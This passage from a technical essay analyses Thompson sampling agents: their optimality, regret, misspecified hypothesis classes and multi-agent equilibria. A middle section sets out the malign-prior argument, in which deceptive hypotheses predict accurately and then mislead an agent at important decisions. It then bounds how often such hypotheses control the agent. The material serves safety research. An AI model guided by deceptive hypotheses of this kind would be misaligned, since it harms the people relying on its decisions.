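The theorem concerns one of several standards that share the name "asymptotic optimality". Leike sets out how they relate:

| Version | What must go to 0 | Bad steps it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability one | Only finitely many above any given size |
| In mean | The expected shortfall at step t | Infinitely many, if their probability goes to 0 |
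| Weak | The average shortfall over the first t steps, with probability one | Infinitely many, if their share of all steps goes to 0 |

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is weakly optimal, because the fraction of steps with mistakes goes to zero. It isn't optimal in mean, because it is certain to make a mistake at each of those steps.

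Conversely, an agent can be optimal in mean and still, with probability one, perform badly infinitely often. Suppose time is divided into blocks, with block n running from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1), and the agent performs badly throughout block n with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks. The expected shortfall goes to 0, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so with probability one the agent has infinitely many bad blocks, and at the end of each one it has performed badly for at least half of all steps so far.

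Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent keeps committing to tests that fail. In 2016 they did not know whether any randomized policy could be strongly optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists one, an algorithm called Inq. It explores according to its expected information gain, and it needs geometric or similar discounting.

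Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, as did Leike's thesis the same year, and no later proof seems to have settled the question. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe the Thompson-sampling agent as weakly optimal, citing earlier work and adding an informal explanation much like Leike's intuition. This explanation shows why the agent's draws improve, but it does not bound the share of time the agent spends on bad draws, and weak optimality depends on that share.

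For arbitrary countable classes, the example with the switch shows that the answer is no, at least when ε_t is 1/t. The average shortfall in that example settles near 0.2 times the long-run weight of ρ. Cohen and colleagues have in mind the much larger class of all computable hypotheses. That class includes hypotheses that would lead the agent to press the switch, so the example doesn't settle their claim.

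### From value to total reward

Discounted value mostly ignores the distant future, so it is an odd measure of performance over a long life. The usual alternative is regret, which after m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for the true world minus that of the agent. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to 0.

No agent can guarantee this in a world with traps, because one unlucky step may ruin everything that follows. Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The world is recoverable if the gap between their values from step t onwards goes to 0 as t grows.

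The result also requires three conditions on the discount function. Every step must have positive weight, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. An agent that gave some steps zero weight would ignore its losses on them. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, as it does when γ_k is 1/k², the agent could spend a fixed fraction of its life on a single exploration, and do so infinitely often.

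Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose the worst policy leaves the agent ten unrewarded steps away from a place where every step gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of the remaining value on the walk back. This loss is the same however late the walk begins, so the world is not recoverable. Under geometric discounting, a recoverable world must allow ever faster recovery.

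Leike and colleagues give a discount function that avoids the problem:

γ_t = e^(−√t) / √t

The total weight from step t onwards is then about 2e^(−√t), and the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 9.2 · √t + 21 steps. This is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000. The horizon grows without limit, but it shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age. An agent that takes the same ten-step walk loses about 4.9% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. Whenever the horizon grows without limit, every finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

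Under these assumptions, an agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The proof turns discounted shortfalls into a bound on undiscounted loss. If the discounted difference in expected reward between the best policy and the agent stays below ε from step t₀ onwards, the regret after m steps is at most

t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_m(ε)

where H_m(ε) is the effective horizon at step m. Take ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and a constant horizon of 459 steps. After a million steps the regret is at most 10,000 + 9,900 + 468, or about 2% of the maximum reward. The theorem guarantees that a suitable t₀ exists for each ε, but nobody can compute it from the prior and the data, so the result has no rate. A regret of m/ln(ln m) would satisfy it, and after a billion steps such an agent would still have lost a third of the maximum reward.

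The bound needs a small shortfall at every step after t₀, including those between draws. The switch example does not meet this requirement, although μ is perfectly recoverable there and geometric discounting satisfies the three conditions. It is recoverable because the best attainable value at any step is the same whether the agent went left or right. An agent that draws ρ half the time still loses about 0.1 per step forever, so its regret grows linearly. The step from in-mean optimality to sublinear regret is correct, but Thompson sampling does not always satisfy the premise.

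### When the truth is missing from the class

Any class of hypotheses small enough for a real program to use will almost certainly exclude the true environment. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses how Thompson sampling then behaves in the simplest interesting case. An agent has two slot machines, or "arms", and two models of their average payouts, both of which may be wrong. It samples one of the two models again at every step.

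Call the models A and B, and let A recommend arm 1 and B recommend arm 2. The outcome depends on which model the data from each arm favor on average. Dai and colleagues measure this for arm i by the drift

Δ_i = KL(truth, B) − KL(truth, A)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model's probabilities for the rewards from arm i fit the real ones. Playing arm i tends to move belief towards A if the drift is positive and towards B if it is negative. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the drift is half the difference between the two models' squared errors.

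Suppose A predicts average rewards of 2 from arm 1 and 1 from arm 2, while B predicts 1 and 2. The true averages decide what happens:

| Regime | Condition | True averages (arm 1, arm 2) | Drifts (Δ_1, Δ_2) | Long-run beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Δ_1 > 0 > Δ_2 | 1.8, 1.6 | +0.3, −0.1 | All weight goes to one model, and luck decides which |
| Uniform dominance | Δ_1 and Δ_2 have the same sign | 1.8, 1.1 | +0.3, +0.4 | All weight goes to the model that fits better on both arms |
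| Self-defeating | Δ_1 < 0 < Δ_2 | 1.3, 1.1 | −0.2, +0.4 | The weights fluctuate for ever |

In the self-confirming case, each model's own arm produces data that support that model. Once belief leans towards B, the agent plays arm 2 more often and gets more evidence for B. With positive probability it ends up playing arm 2 for ever and losing 0.2 per step. This resembles the lock-in of a Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior. Random draws do not prevent it, because the chance of drawing A shrinks towards 0. Adding a third hypothesis with the true averages would prevent the lock-in, since the weight of a true hypothesis never converges to 0.

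In the self-defeating case, models A and B each predict a reward of 2 from the arm they recommend, but both arms give much less. When the agent trusts A, it plays arm 1, gets less than A predicted, and shifts its belief to B. It then plays arm 2, gets less than B predicted, and shifts back. Posterior weights only compare hypotheses with one another, so a model that has predicted badly regains weight when the other predicts worse. In the long run the shifts toward A and toward B must balance, which happens if the agent plays arm 1 two thirds of the time. It loses 0.2 on each of the remaining plays, or about 0.07 per step on average, and no amount of data reduces the loss.

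Dai and colleagues' summary of long-run losses lists a regret of zero for uniform dominance. This assumes that the better-fitting model also recommends the better arm, which need not be true. Suppose the true averages of arms 1 and 2 are 2.5 and 2.8, model A predicts 3 and 2.9, and model B predicts 0 and 1. A fits far better on both arms, so it ends up with all the weight, and the agent settles on arm 1, which is the worse one.

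Dai and colleagues illustrate the regimes with a monopolist who sets prices while learning about demand. The firm has an optimistic and a pessimistic model of how large demand is, and both are wrong about how sharply demand falls as the price rises. If the firm underestimates this sensitivity, it sells less at the high price than both models predicted, which favors the pessimistic model and a low price. It then sells more at the low price than both predicted, which favors the optimistic model and a high price. For a range of true demand levels, the firm switches between prices forever, although the market does not change. If the firm overestimates the sensitivity, it settles permanently on one price, which may be the wrong one.

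With more than two models, beliefs can keep fluctuating among all of them only if some mixture of their recommended actions makes the drifts cancel, and even that is not sufficient. Dai and colleagues argue that this condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of models grows, at least when the errors are roughly symmetric, so they expect an agent with a large model class to narrow its beliefs to one model or a few. Their setting is far simpler than general reinforcement learning, since rewards do not depend on the past and the agent samples a new model at every step. But an agent in a more complex environment could face the same two-armed choice, so the failures carry over.

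### Several learning agents

Including the truth in an agent's class is especially hard when the world contains other learning agents, because the class must then contain their policies, which depend in turn on what they believe about the agent. Game theorists say that such a class contains a "grain of truth". Leike's thesis and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) construct a large class of this kind using a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle themselves. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over this class, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues judge that the 2016 work did not fully solve the original problem, which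 was about Bayes-optimal players, and they give a solution for repeated games whose rules the players know. For unknown games they still use Thompson sampling and prove convergence by applying the single-agent optimality result to each player, so any weakness in that result also affects theirs. An equilibrium can also be bad for the players, as when both sides defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study reach an equilibrium by planning based on their predictions rather than by sampling.

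## How often a deceptive hypothesis gains control

A Thompson-sampling agent escapes a dogmatic prior because it eventually acts on every hypothesis that keeps some posterior weight. This also lets deceptive hypotheses control the agent. In each sampling period, the chance that the agent acts on one of them equals their combined posterior weight. The risk therefore depends on their prior weight and how fast evidence reduces it.

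A class of a few hand-written models might contain no harmful deceptive hypothesis. The universal prior covers every computable hypothesis, and according to one much-debated argument, some of those with the most weight are malign.

### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the argument, and Mark Xu (2020) sets it out at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior is the universal prior in its original role of predicting a sequence of symbols. It gives shorter programs more weight, however long they take to run, so a short program can get a lot of weight even if it simulates an entire universe for billions of years and then reads its output from some spot in that universe.

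Xu's example of a small universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He estimates 6 bytes for the rule in the most favorable programming language, 8 for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and 2 for a way to read the output. These figures are guesses, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for any universe that produces reasoning beings.

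Suppose such beings exist and care about what happens in other universes. They can work out that someone in another universe may be using the universal prior, and that their own universe is one of the programs in it. Programs that predict badly lose weight, so the beings have a reason to simulate the other universe and output accurate predictions of what the observer there will see. When the observer faces an important decision, the beings output whatever prediction leads to the choice they prefer. Until then, the observer can't tell their program from one that will keep predicting accurately.

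An honest program has to specify where and when in the observer's universe the data come from. The beings can instead concentrate on places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the beings' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses give the beings an advantage of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits of program length.

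Cole Wyeth (2025), a former skeptic, describes a variant in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* in which the beings run many simulations of the observer's universe and interfere in them just after important decisions. The observer then has to take seriously that it may be in one of these simulations and may suffer for a choice the simulators dislike. In Wyeth's analysis, the weight of this hypothesis depends on whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to describe than a pointer to this particular observer. He isn't sure which is longer, but he argues that the pointer can't be much longer, because intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so an intelligent observer takes few bits to describe given its laws.

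The problem may not depend on the universal prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) claims that the malign-prior argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. If he is right, a designer can't solve the problem just by choosing a different prior.

### Objections to the argument

If a program needs extra code to switch from accurate to false predictions, honest programs should outweigh it. The hypothesis η in the dogmatic prior does need such code, since its punishment is written into its definition. Xu argues that the beings' program does not, because it specifies only a universe, and the beings in it decide for themselves when to deceive.

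Beings in different universes will also want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that very few universes may be both simple enough to have much weight and inhabited by beings who care about any given decision. This is plausible, but the argument then relies on one unknown civilization whose goals the observer would struggle to guess.

Computability is a more serious difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program cannot calculate its predictions or simulate an observer who uses it. They can simulate observers who use a computable approximation. But anyone who designs an approximation for practical use will probably favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits is extremely slow. The beings would therefore have very little weight in the approximations they can analyze, although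 they would still have weight in the universal prior.

Defenders reply that the beings don't need an exact simulation. An expert on a government panel can often guess which arguments will sway the ministers without simulating them or the other experts. It is unclear whether rough reasoning would be enough here, because the beings have to predict a particular observer's decision in great detail. Wyeth adds that they must also evolve early in their universe's history, have a great deal of computing power, and care strongly about other universes. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

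The most important objection for a learning agent is that feedback removes malign hypotheses. Leike and Hutter limit a passive predictor's errors to a multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and that limit applies here too. To see why, suppose every hypothesis makes definite predictions, and the malign ones outweigh the honest one by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. Whenever the weighted majority of hypotheses predicts wrongly and the observer sees the outcome, at least half of the total weight disappears. The honest hypothesis loses nothing, so its share at least doubles. After about 30 such errors, it has most of the weight.

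However, this count covers only predictions that the observer can check. If some important decisions bring no feedback and the beings can recognize them, they can make false predictions only for those decisions and lose no weight. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person proposes a computable version of the prior, with limits on program length and running time, that keeps a similar error bound. Another replies that the bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so a hypothesis containing goal-directed beings could stay within the bound and still mislead the observer when it mattered.

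The reply is stronger for an agent that acts than for a passive predictor, because an acting agent never checks its predictions about actions it doesn't take. The agent also has less time to learn from feedback if a single wrong decision does lasting damage.

Most of this debate concerns whether malign hypotheses would outweigh honest ones, but a Thompson-sampling agent can act on malign hypotheses that have far less weight. If they have a thousandth of the weight, the agent still acts on one of them in about one period out of a thousand.

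### A bound on the number of controlled periods

The following bound is derived from the update rule and is not a published theorem. Let D be a set of deceptive hypotheses and μ the true hypothesis. Each percept multiplies the ratio of a hypothesis's weight to μ's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that percept, divided by the probability μ assigned to it. Suppose μ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while a false hypothesis ν gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. A reward of 1 then multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.2. Each happens half the time, so the average factor is 1.

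The average factor is never above 1, whatever the agent does. It falls below 1 when ν gives some probability to percepts that are impossible under μ. Mathematicians call a quantity that never increases in expectation a supermartingale. Summing over the hypotheses in D, the expected value of w(D | h)/w(μ | h) is therefore at most its starting value, w(D)/w(μ). The posterior weight of D is no larger than this ratio, because w(μ | h) is at most 1. After K sampling periods,

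expected number of periods controlled by D ≤ K · w(D)/w(μ)

If D has a prior weight of 0.001 and μ has 0.01, the bound is one period in ten, far more than the prior weight of D suggests. The reason is that evidence may refute the rest of the class, which holds 98.9% of the weight at the start. If D and μ then share all the weight in their original proportion, D has 1/11 of it and controls about 9% of periods. (A slightly more careful argument replaces w(D)/w(μ) by w(D)/(w(D) + w(μ)), which gives exactly 1/11 here.)

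Under a simplicity prior, the ratio depends on the difference in program length. Deceptive hypotheses whose programs are 10 bits longer than μ's have about a thousandth of its weight, and those whose programs are 10 bits shorter have about a thousand times its weight. In the second case, the careful version of the bound gives almost no protection, because it allows them to control up to 99.9% of all periods.

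The ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' weight to the truth's can rise by luck, but a standard inequality for supermartingales limits the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value to 1/c. If the deceptive hypotheses start with a total weight of 0.001 and the truth starts with 0.01, the deceptive hypotheses have at most a 10% chance of ever matching the truth's weight.

### How fast evidence removes a deceptive hypothesis

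The bound allows for the worst case, in which the agent never gathers evidence against D, but in most cases controlling the agent exposes a hypothesis to tests. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, each observation multiplies the ratio of D's weight to the truth's weight by a factor that averages 1, but the factor's logarithm averages about −0.51. A typical run of observations shrinks the ratio quickly, and rare runs that favor D keep the average at 1. On average, each observation gives about 0.51 nats of evidence against D. One nat of evidence against a hypothesis divides its weight relative to the truth by e, or about 2.72.

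Suppose a single deceptive hypothesis has weight w = 0.001, the rest of the class does not change, and only the periods that the hypothesis controls provide evidence about it. Its total number of controlled periods then depends on how much evidence each one brings:

| Evidence from a controlled period | Expected controlled periods among K | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete refutation | 1 − (1 − w)^K, never above 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
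| d = 0.1 nats | about (1/d) · ln(1 + wdK) | 0.95 | 46 |
| None | wK | 1 | 1,000 |

A hypothesis that predicts a reward with certainty loses all its weight if the reward doesn't arrive during the first period it controls, so it can do harm only once.

This limit applies to each hypothesis separately. Suppose the weight of 0.001 is spread evenly over a thousand hypotheses, each predicting a reward from a different lever. Refuting one leaves the other 999 in place, so over a million periods the agent draws about 632 of them and fails once with each. For any class, the share of periods lost to these failures still goes to 0, because the total weight is finite and each refutation removes some of it.

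When evidence refutes the hypothesis gradually, its weight after n controlled periods is about w · e^(−dn), so the average wait for the next controlled period is e^(dn)/w periods. The first takes 1,000 periods on average, and after 46 controlled periods the next wait is about 99,500. Because the waits grow exponentially, the number of controlled periods grows with the logarithm of K, as shown in the table. Increasing K from a million to a billion adds only about 69 controlled periods.

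Small errors typically produce evidence this weak. Suppose a button pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a hypothesis puts the chance of a 1 at 51%. A sampling period of 459 presses gives about 0.09 nats of evidence against it. If a period gives 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality, a general bound relating evidence to probability, implies that the reward from following the hypothesis for that period falls short of its prediction by at most about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis that badly overstates the reward it will deliver within a period therefore can't stay in this category. The inequality doesn't limit how far the hypothesis understates the reward of other policies.

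Some false hypotheses are never refuted because their errors don't show up in what the agent observes while following them. Threatening hypotheses are the familiar example. A hypothesis that predicts a reward after 2,000 steps of preparation can also remain untested if the agent draws a different hypothesis after 459 steps and abandons the preparation. Discounting limits how much the agent gives up for such a reward, because at the time of the draw, rewards beyond the sampling period carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight.

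Leike and colleagues assume that the agent observes its reward at every step, but many real systems would not. An agent that gives medical advice may never learn what happened to most of the patients. A hypothesis that is wrong about those patients keeps its weight no matter how often the agent acts on it, and the number of bad periods grows in proportion to K.

A malign hypothesis of the kind Xu describes would also fall into this category, though most of the periods it controls would be harmless because it would make the same predictions and recommend the same actions as the truth in ordinary periods. The harm depends on the number M of important decisions without feedback. A hypothesis with weight w controls w · M of these decisions on average, so with a weight of 0.001 and ten such decisions, the agent has about a 1% chance of getting at least one wrong. Ordinary successes do not reduce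 this chance, because they are equally good evidence for the malign hypothesis and the truth.

### A false promise

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and can pull a lever only once. It gives weight 0.001 to the hypothesis that pulling the lever brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and 0.999 to the hypothesis that pulling it brings 0 at every later step. The second hypothesis is true.

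A Bayes-optimal agent values pulling at 0.001 and staying at 0.5, so it never pulls. As with the dogmatic prior, the weights stay the same until the agent pulls.

A Thompson-sampling agent pulls the lever as soon as it draws the promise. The chance that it has done so after K periods is 1 − 0.999^K:

| Sampling periods | Steps at 459 per period | Chance that the agent has pulled the lever |
|---|---|---|
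| 1 | 459 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 45,900 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 459,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 2,295,000 | 99.3% |

The agent is certain to pull the lever eventually. This counts as complete refutation in the table of refutation rates, because the deceptive hypothesis controls a single period and then loses all its weight. But the agent loses every later reward because of that one period, so the number of controlled periods is a poor measure of harm when the damage is permanent.

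Because of discounting, the agent's own measure of value barely reflects this loss. At a discount factor of 0.99, the sampling policy's initial value is 0.4995, compared with 0.5 for never pulling. The example also satisfies the optimality theorem. The agent's shortfall at each draw is about 0.0005 before the pull and 0 afterwards, because no policy can earn anything in the trap. The expected shortfall goes to 0 only because the agent is increasingly likely to be in the trap already.

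Like the severity of a threat, the size of a promise does not affect the agent's chance of testing it, as long as pulling the lever is the best policy under that hypothesis. This can also protect the agent. If its current reward were only 0.0005, a Bayes-optimal agent would pull the lever at the first step, because 0.001 is more than 0.0005. A Thompson-sampling agent would still have only a 0.1% chance of pulling it in each period. In an averaging agent, a hypothesis's influence is proportional to its weight times its stakes, so a large enough promise can determine the agent's actions even if the hypothesis has a tiny weight.

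### Proportional and threshold influence

Under Thompson sampling, control is proportional to weight. Two other ways of turning the same beliefs into actions work by thresholds:

- In a weighted vote, each hypothesis votes for the action it rates best, and the agent takes the action with the most total weight behind it.
- An agent that maximizes over the mixture takes the action with the highest average value, as a Bayes-optimal agent does.

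A simpler rule than the vote is to follow the single heaviest hypothesis. A deceptive hypothesis can easily gain control under this rule, because which hypothesis is heaviest depends on how the designer divides the class. For example, a deceptive hypothesis with weight 0.3 is the heaviest if the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over ten honest ones, but it loses the vote if those ten agree on an action. With only two hypotheses, the two rules are equivalent.

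In the lever example, suppose the deceptive hypothesis has a much larger weight. The chance that the agent pulls the lever at its first decision is then:

| Weight of the false promise | Thompson sampling | Weighted vote | Maximizing over the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The vote always switches at a weight of 0.5. The threshold for maximizing over the mixture equals the agent's current reward, which is 0.5 here. If the current reward were 0.7 per step, an agent maximizing over the mixture would refuse a promise with weight 0.6, but the vote would still go to the promise.

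With a deceptive majority of 60%, Thompson sampling does better than either threshold rule at the first decision. If the lever remains available, though, sampling only delays the mistake by a few periods, because the chance that the agent makes five draws without drawing the promise is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

The advantage lasts if the agent faces many separate decisions and never learns how they turned out. Suppose deceptive hypotheses hold 60% of the weight and favor the wrong option in each of 100 such decisions. The vote gets all 100 wrong, while Thompson sampling gets about 60 wrong. If the deceptive weight were 40%, the vote would get every decision right, and Thompson sampling would still get about 40 wrong.

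Someone who considers every deceptive weight between 0 and 1 equally likely should expect proportional influence and a majority threshold to each get half of the decisions wrong, but the two rules spread the errors differently. Proportional influence is preferable when a few correct decisions are enough, as when a laboratory tries a hundred candidate drugs and needs one that works. A threshold is preferable when a single wrong decision would be disastrous and the honest hypotheses probably hold the majority.

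Adding random exploration to a threshold rule does not reproduce what Thompson sampling does. Suppose the agent follows the vote but takes a random action at step t with probability 1/t. A threatening hypothesis with a majority of the weight falsely predicts ruin from some action, but only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chance that the agent explores at none of those steps is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)⋯, or about 29%. In those runs, the hypothesis keeps its majority and controls the agent at every one of those steps, which could be the only ones that matter.

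If the agent instead drew a hypothesis at every step, it would have a fixed chance of drawing the truth at each of these steps, so it would eventually take the action and refute the threat. The same fixed chance makes the agent pull the false lever in the previous example. An agent that draws from its posterior cannot reliably test rare threats without also testing rare promises, unless something other than the weights distinguishes the two.

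### Small errors in the prior

The weight of deceptive hypotheses can also be treated as an error in the agent's prior. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study how much reward Thompson sampling loses when its prior is slightly wrong. They point out that over a very long life, almost any prior that gives the truth some weight is good enough, since the agent will eventually learn. The prior matters more when the agent has little time to learn. For example, a news website may have only a few chances to recommend articles to a new visitor before the visitor leaves.

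In their setting, nature draws a world from a correct prior P, and the agent uses a different prior P′ for H steps, drawing a new hypothesis at each step. The error ε is the total-variation distance between P and P′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of worlds. Moving 0.001 of the weight onto deceptive hypotheses that had none before gives ε = 0.001. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from that with the correct one by at most

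2 · H² · ε

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this by first showing that Thompson sampling's action probabilities differ between two posteriors by no more than the posteriors themselves differ. The posteriors may differ greatly after some histories, but those histories are rare. On average over the data that the correct prior generates, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε, however much the agent has learned. Over H steps, the chance that the wrong prior leads the agent to a different history is therefore at most 2Hε. A different history lowers the total reward by at most H, which gives the second factor of H.

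For ε = 0.00001 and H = 1,000, the loss is at most 20 of a possible 1,000 units. For H = 10,000 it is at most 2,000 of 10,000, and from H = 50,000 onwards the bound is at least the total reward available, so it is useless. The false lever causes a loss of the same order. If the agent draws at every step and gives the promise a weight of 0.00001, its expected loss over 1,000 steps is about 2.5 units, because it risks all the remaining reward at each draw.

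The quadratic growth can occur without a trap. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two priors over ordinary slot machines for which Thompson sampling loses about H²ε/2 when there are many more machines than steps and ε is much smaller than 1/H. With ε = 0.00001 and H = 1,000, that is 5 units, a quarter of the upper bound. They note that this is consistent with the known result that Thompson sampling's regret grows only as the square root of H for a fixed number of machines, because that guarantee is uninformative when the machines outnumber the steps.

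They also test wrong priors in simulation, using six slot machines, episodes of ten plays and 100 runs per method. Agents that first estimated the prior from earlier episodes soon earned more than an agent with a fixed wrong prior. When an agent estimated only the average payouts and ignored which machines tend to be good together, its earnings leveled off well below those of an agent with the correct prior. Nobody chose the errors in this test to mislead the agent, so it shows the harm from a poor prior but not from a malign one.

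The result also covers other rules that act on random draws. One such rule draws k hypotheses at each step and takes the action with the highest reward under any of them, and its bound is k times larger. If a false promise has weight 0.001 and k = 10, the chance of acting on it rises from 0.1% to about 1% per decision. The extreme case is a rule that always takes a particular action if the prior gives any weight to that action being best. Simchowitz and colleagues use this rule to show that some agents have no such bound, because an arbitrarily small change to the prior can completely change their behavior.

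An agent that plans its whole life by maximizing expected reward over the mixture is less sensitive to errors in the prior than Thompson sampling. Changing the prior by ε changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most Hε. By the same comparison of policies as in the optimality proof, the policy that looks best under the wrong prior therefore loses at most 2Hε under the correct one. When the prior is nearly right, this bound is smaller than the one for Thompson sampling by a factor of H. For ε = 0.00001 and H = 1,000, the bounds are 0.02 and 20 units.

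Neither bound is useful when the prior is far from correct. The dogmatic prior puts about half or more of its weight on a single false threat, so ε is at least about 0.5, and both bounds exceed the total reward the agent could earn. Both bounds also average over worlds drawn from the correct prior, and nobody knows what the correct prior would be for an agent with a universal prior.

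## How long a sampled hypothesis stays in control

Simchowitz and colleagues' bound covers an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step. The agent that Leike and colleagues study keeps each hypothesis for an effective horizon, which is 459 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. How long the agent keeps a hypothesis affects both what it can discover and how much harm a deceptive hypothesis can do.

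### Why the agent commits to one draw

Suppose an agent gets a large reward at the end of a path of ten particular actions, and any other action sends it back to the start. One hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, predicts the reward, and its optimal policy is to follow the path. The optimal policy under every other hypothesis is to stay off the path. All the hypotheses make the same predictions except about the last step, so their weights don't change along the way.

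An agent that keeps its sampled hypothesis walks the whole path with probability 0.1. An agent that resamples at every step has to draw the same hypothesis ten times in a row, which has probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. On average, the first agent needs about 4,600 steps to find the reward, and the second needs about 11 billion.

Redrawing at every step can also protect the agent. If a deceptive hypothesis has weight 0.001 and causes damage only when the agent follows it for ten consecutive actions, an agent that redraws at every step has a 1 in 10^30 chance of following it for all ten on any given attempt.

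Redrawing at every step does not protect against harm that a single action can cause, and it makes such harm happen sooner. In the false lever example, a committed agent draws once in 459 steps and has a 0.1% chance of pulling the lever in that time. An agent that redraws at every step draws 459 times, so its chance is 37%.

A single step is also enough to test the dogmatic prior. In the two-hypothesis example, the agent deviates as soon as it draws the true hypothesis μ. This takes 101 steps on average with a new draw at every step, compared with 46,000 for a committed agent. Even if the deviation gave no reward and the agent then drew η again and went back to obeying, the next ordinary reward of 0.5 would refute η, which predicts zero reward forever after a deviation. The belief that a ten-step path leads nowhere is harder to refute, because it is wrong only about the end of the path.

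The table compares three rules over 459 steps. It assumes that weights stay fixed until the agent succeeds and that drawing any other hypothesis sends the agent back to the start.

| When the agent redraws | Finishes a ten-step path to a real reward (weight 0.1) | Finishes a ten-step harmful plan (weight 0.001) | Pulls the false lever (weight 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1 in 25 million | less than 1 in 10^27 | 37% |
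| With probability 0.01 after each step | about 40% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| After 459 steps | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Cutting the average period from 459 steps to 100 makes both ten-step plans more likely, because the agent samples hypotheses more often and most of them still stay in control for at least ten steps. Shortening the period hinders a plan only when the period becomes about as short as the plan.

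Ortega and Braun point out that the agent does not know which policy is right or how long it must run that policy to get decisive evidence, so it has to try every policy for every finite length of time. Redrawing the hypothesis at every step eventually does this. If a hypothesis keeps a weight of 0.1, the probability that its policy controls n given steps in a row is 0.1^n. Such a run will eventually occur, but each extra step makes the expected wait about ten times longer.

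This fails if the required path gets longer over time. Suppose the path takes 2 · log₁₀(t) actions at step t, which is 12 actions at step 1,000,000. A run that starts at step t then succeeds with probability 1/t², so the chance that any run after step 1,000,000 succeeds is about one in a million. A committed agent would still complete the path one time in ten.

### A failed test that the agent does not break off

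Commitment makes the agent finish tests that are no longer worth finishing. Leike and colleagues use an example, developed with Stuart Armstrong, to show that this prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. The agent starts in a home state and has two actions, α and β:

- At home, β pays ½ and leaves the agent there, while α pays 0 and leads to a second state.
- From the second state, β pays 0 and leads home. Taking α again also pays 0 and costs at least one further unrewarded step before the agent is home.

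In the true world, ν_∞, these rules never change. For every k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the class also contains a false world ν_k that behaves exactly like ν_∞ up to step k. After step k, taking α twice from home in ν_k leads to a better state.

Until the agent takes α twice after step k, it sees nothing that distinguishes ν_k from ν_∞, so the weight of ν_k never falls below its prior weight. The agent eventually draws ν_k or another world like it. It takes α and receives 0, as both worlds predict. The best action in the true world is now β, but the agent is still following the best policy for ν_k, in which the first α is useful only because it allows the second. It therefore takes α again and finds nothing.

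Measured from the second state, turning back is worth γ/2 and going on is worth at most γ²/2. The shortfall is therefore at least

(γ − γ²)/2

This is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 0.125 at γ = 0.5. The failed trip rules out every ν_k with k up to the current step, but infinitely many later ones remain. With probability one the agent makes infinitely many such trips, each with a shortfall at least this large, while strong optimality allows only finitely many shortfalls of this size.

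Thompson sampling remains optimal in mean because the trips become rare. If ν_∞ has prior weight ½ and each ν_k has 2^−(k+1), then after a failed trip at step 20 the remaining false worlds have a combined posterior weight of about one in a million. The loss on each trip is small here only because the detour is short. If going on took 100 extra unrewarded steps instead of one, the shortfall at γ = 0.99 would be 0.31.

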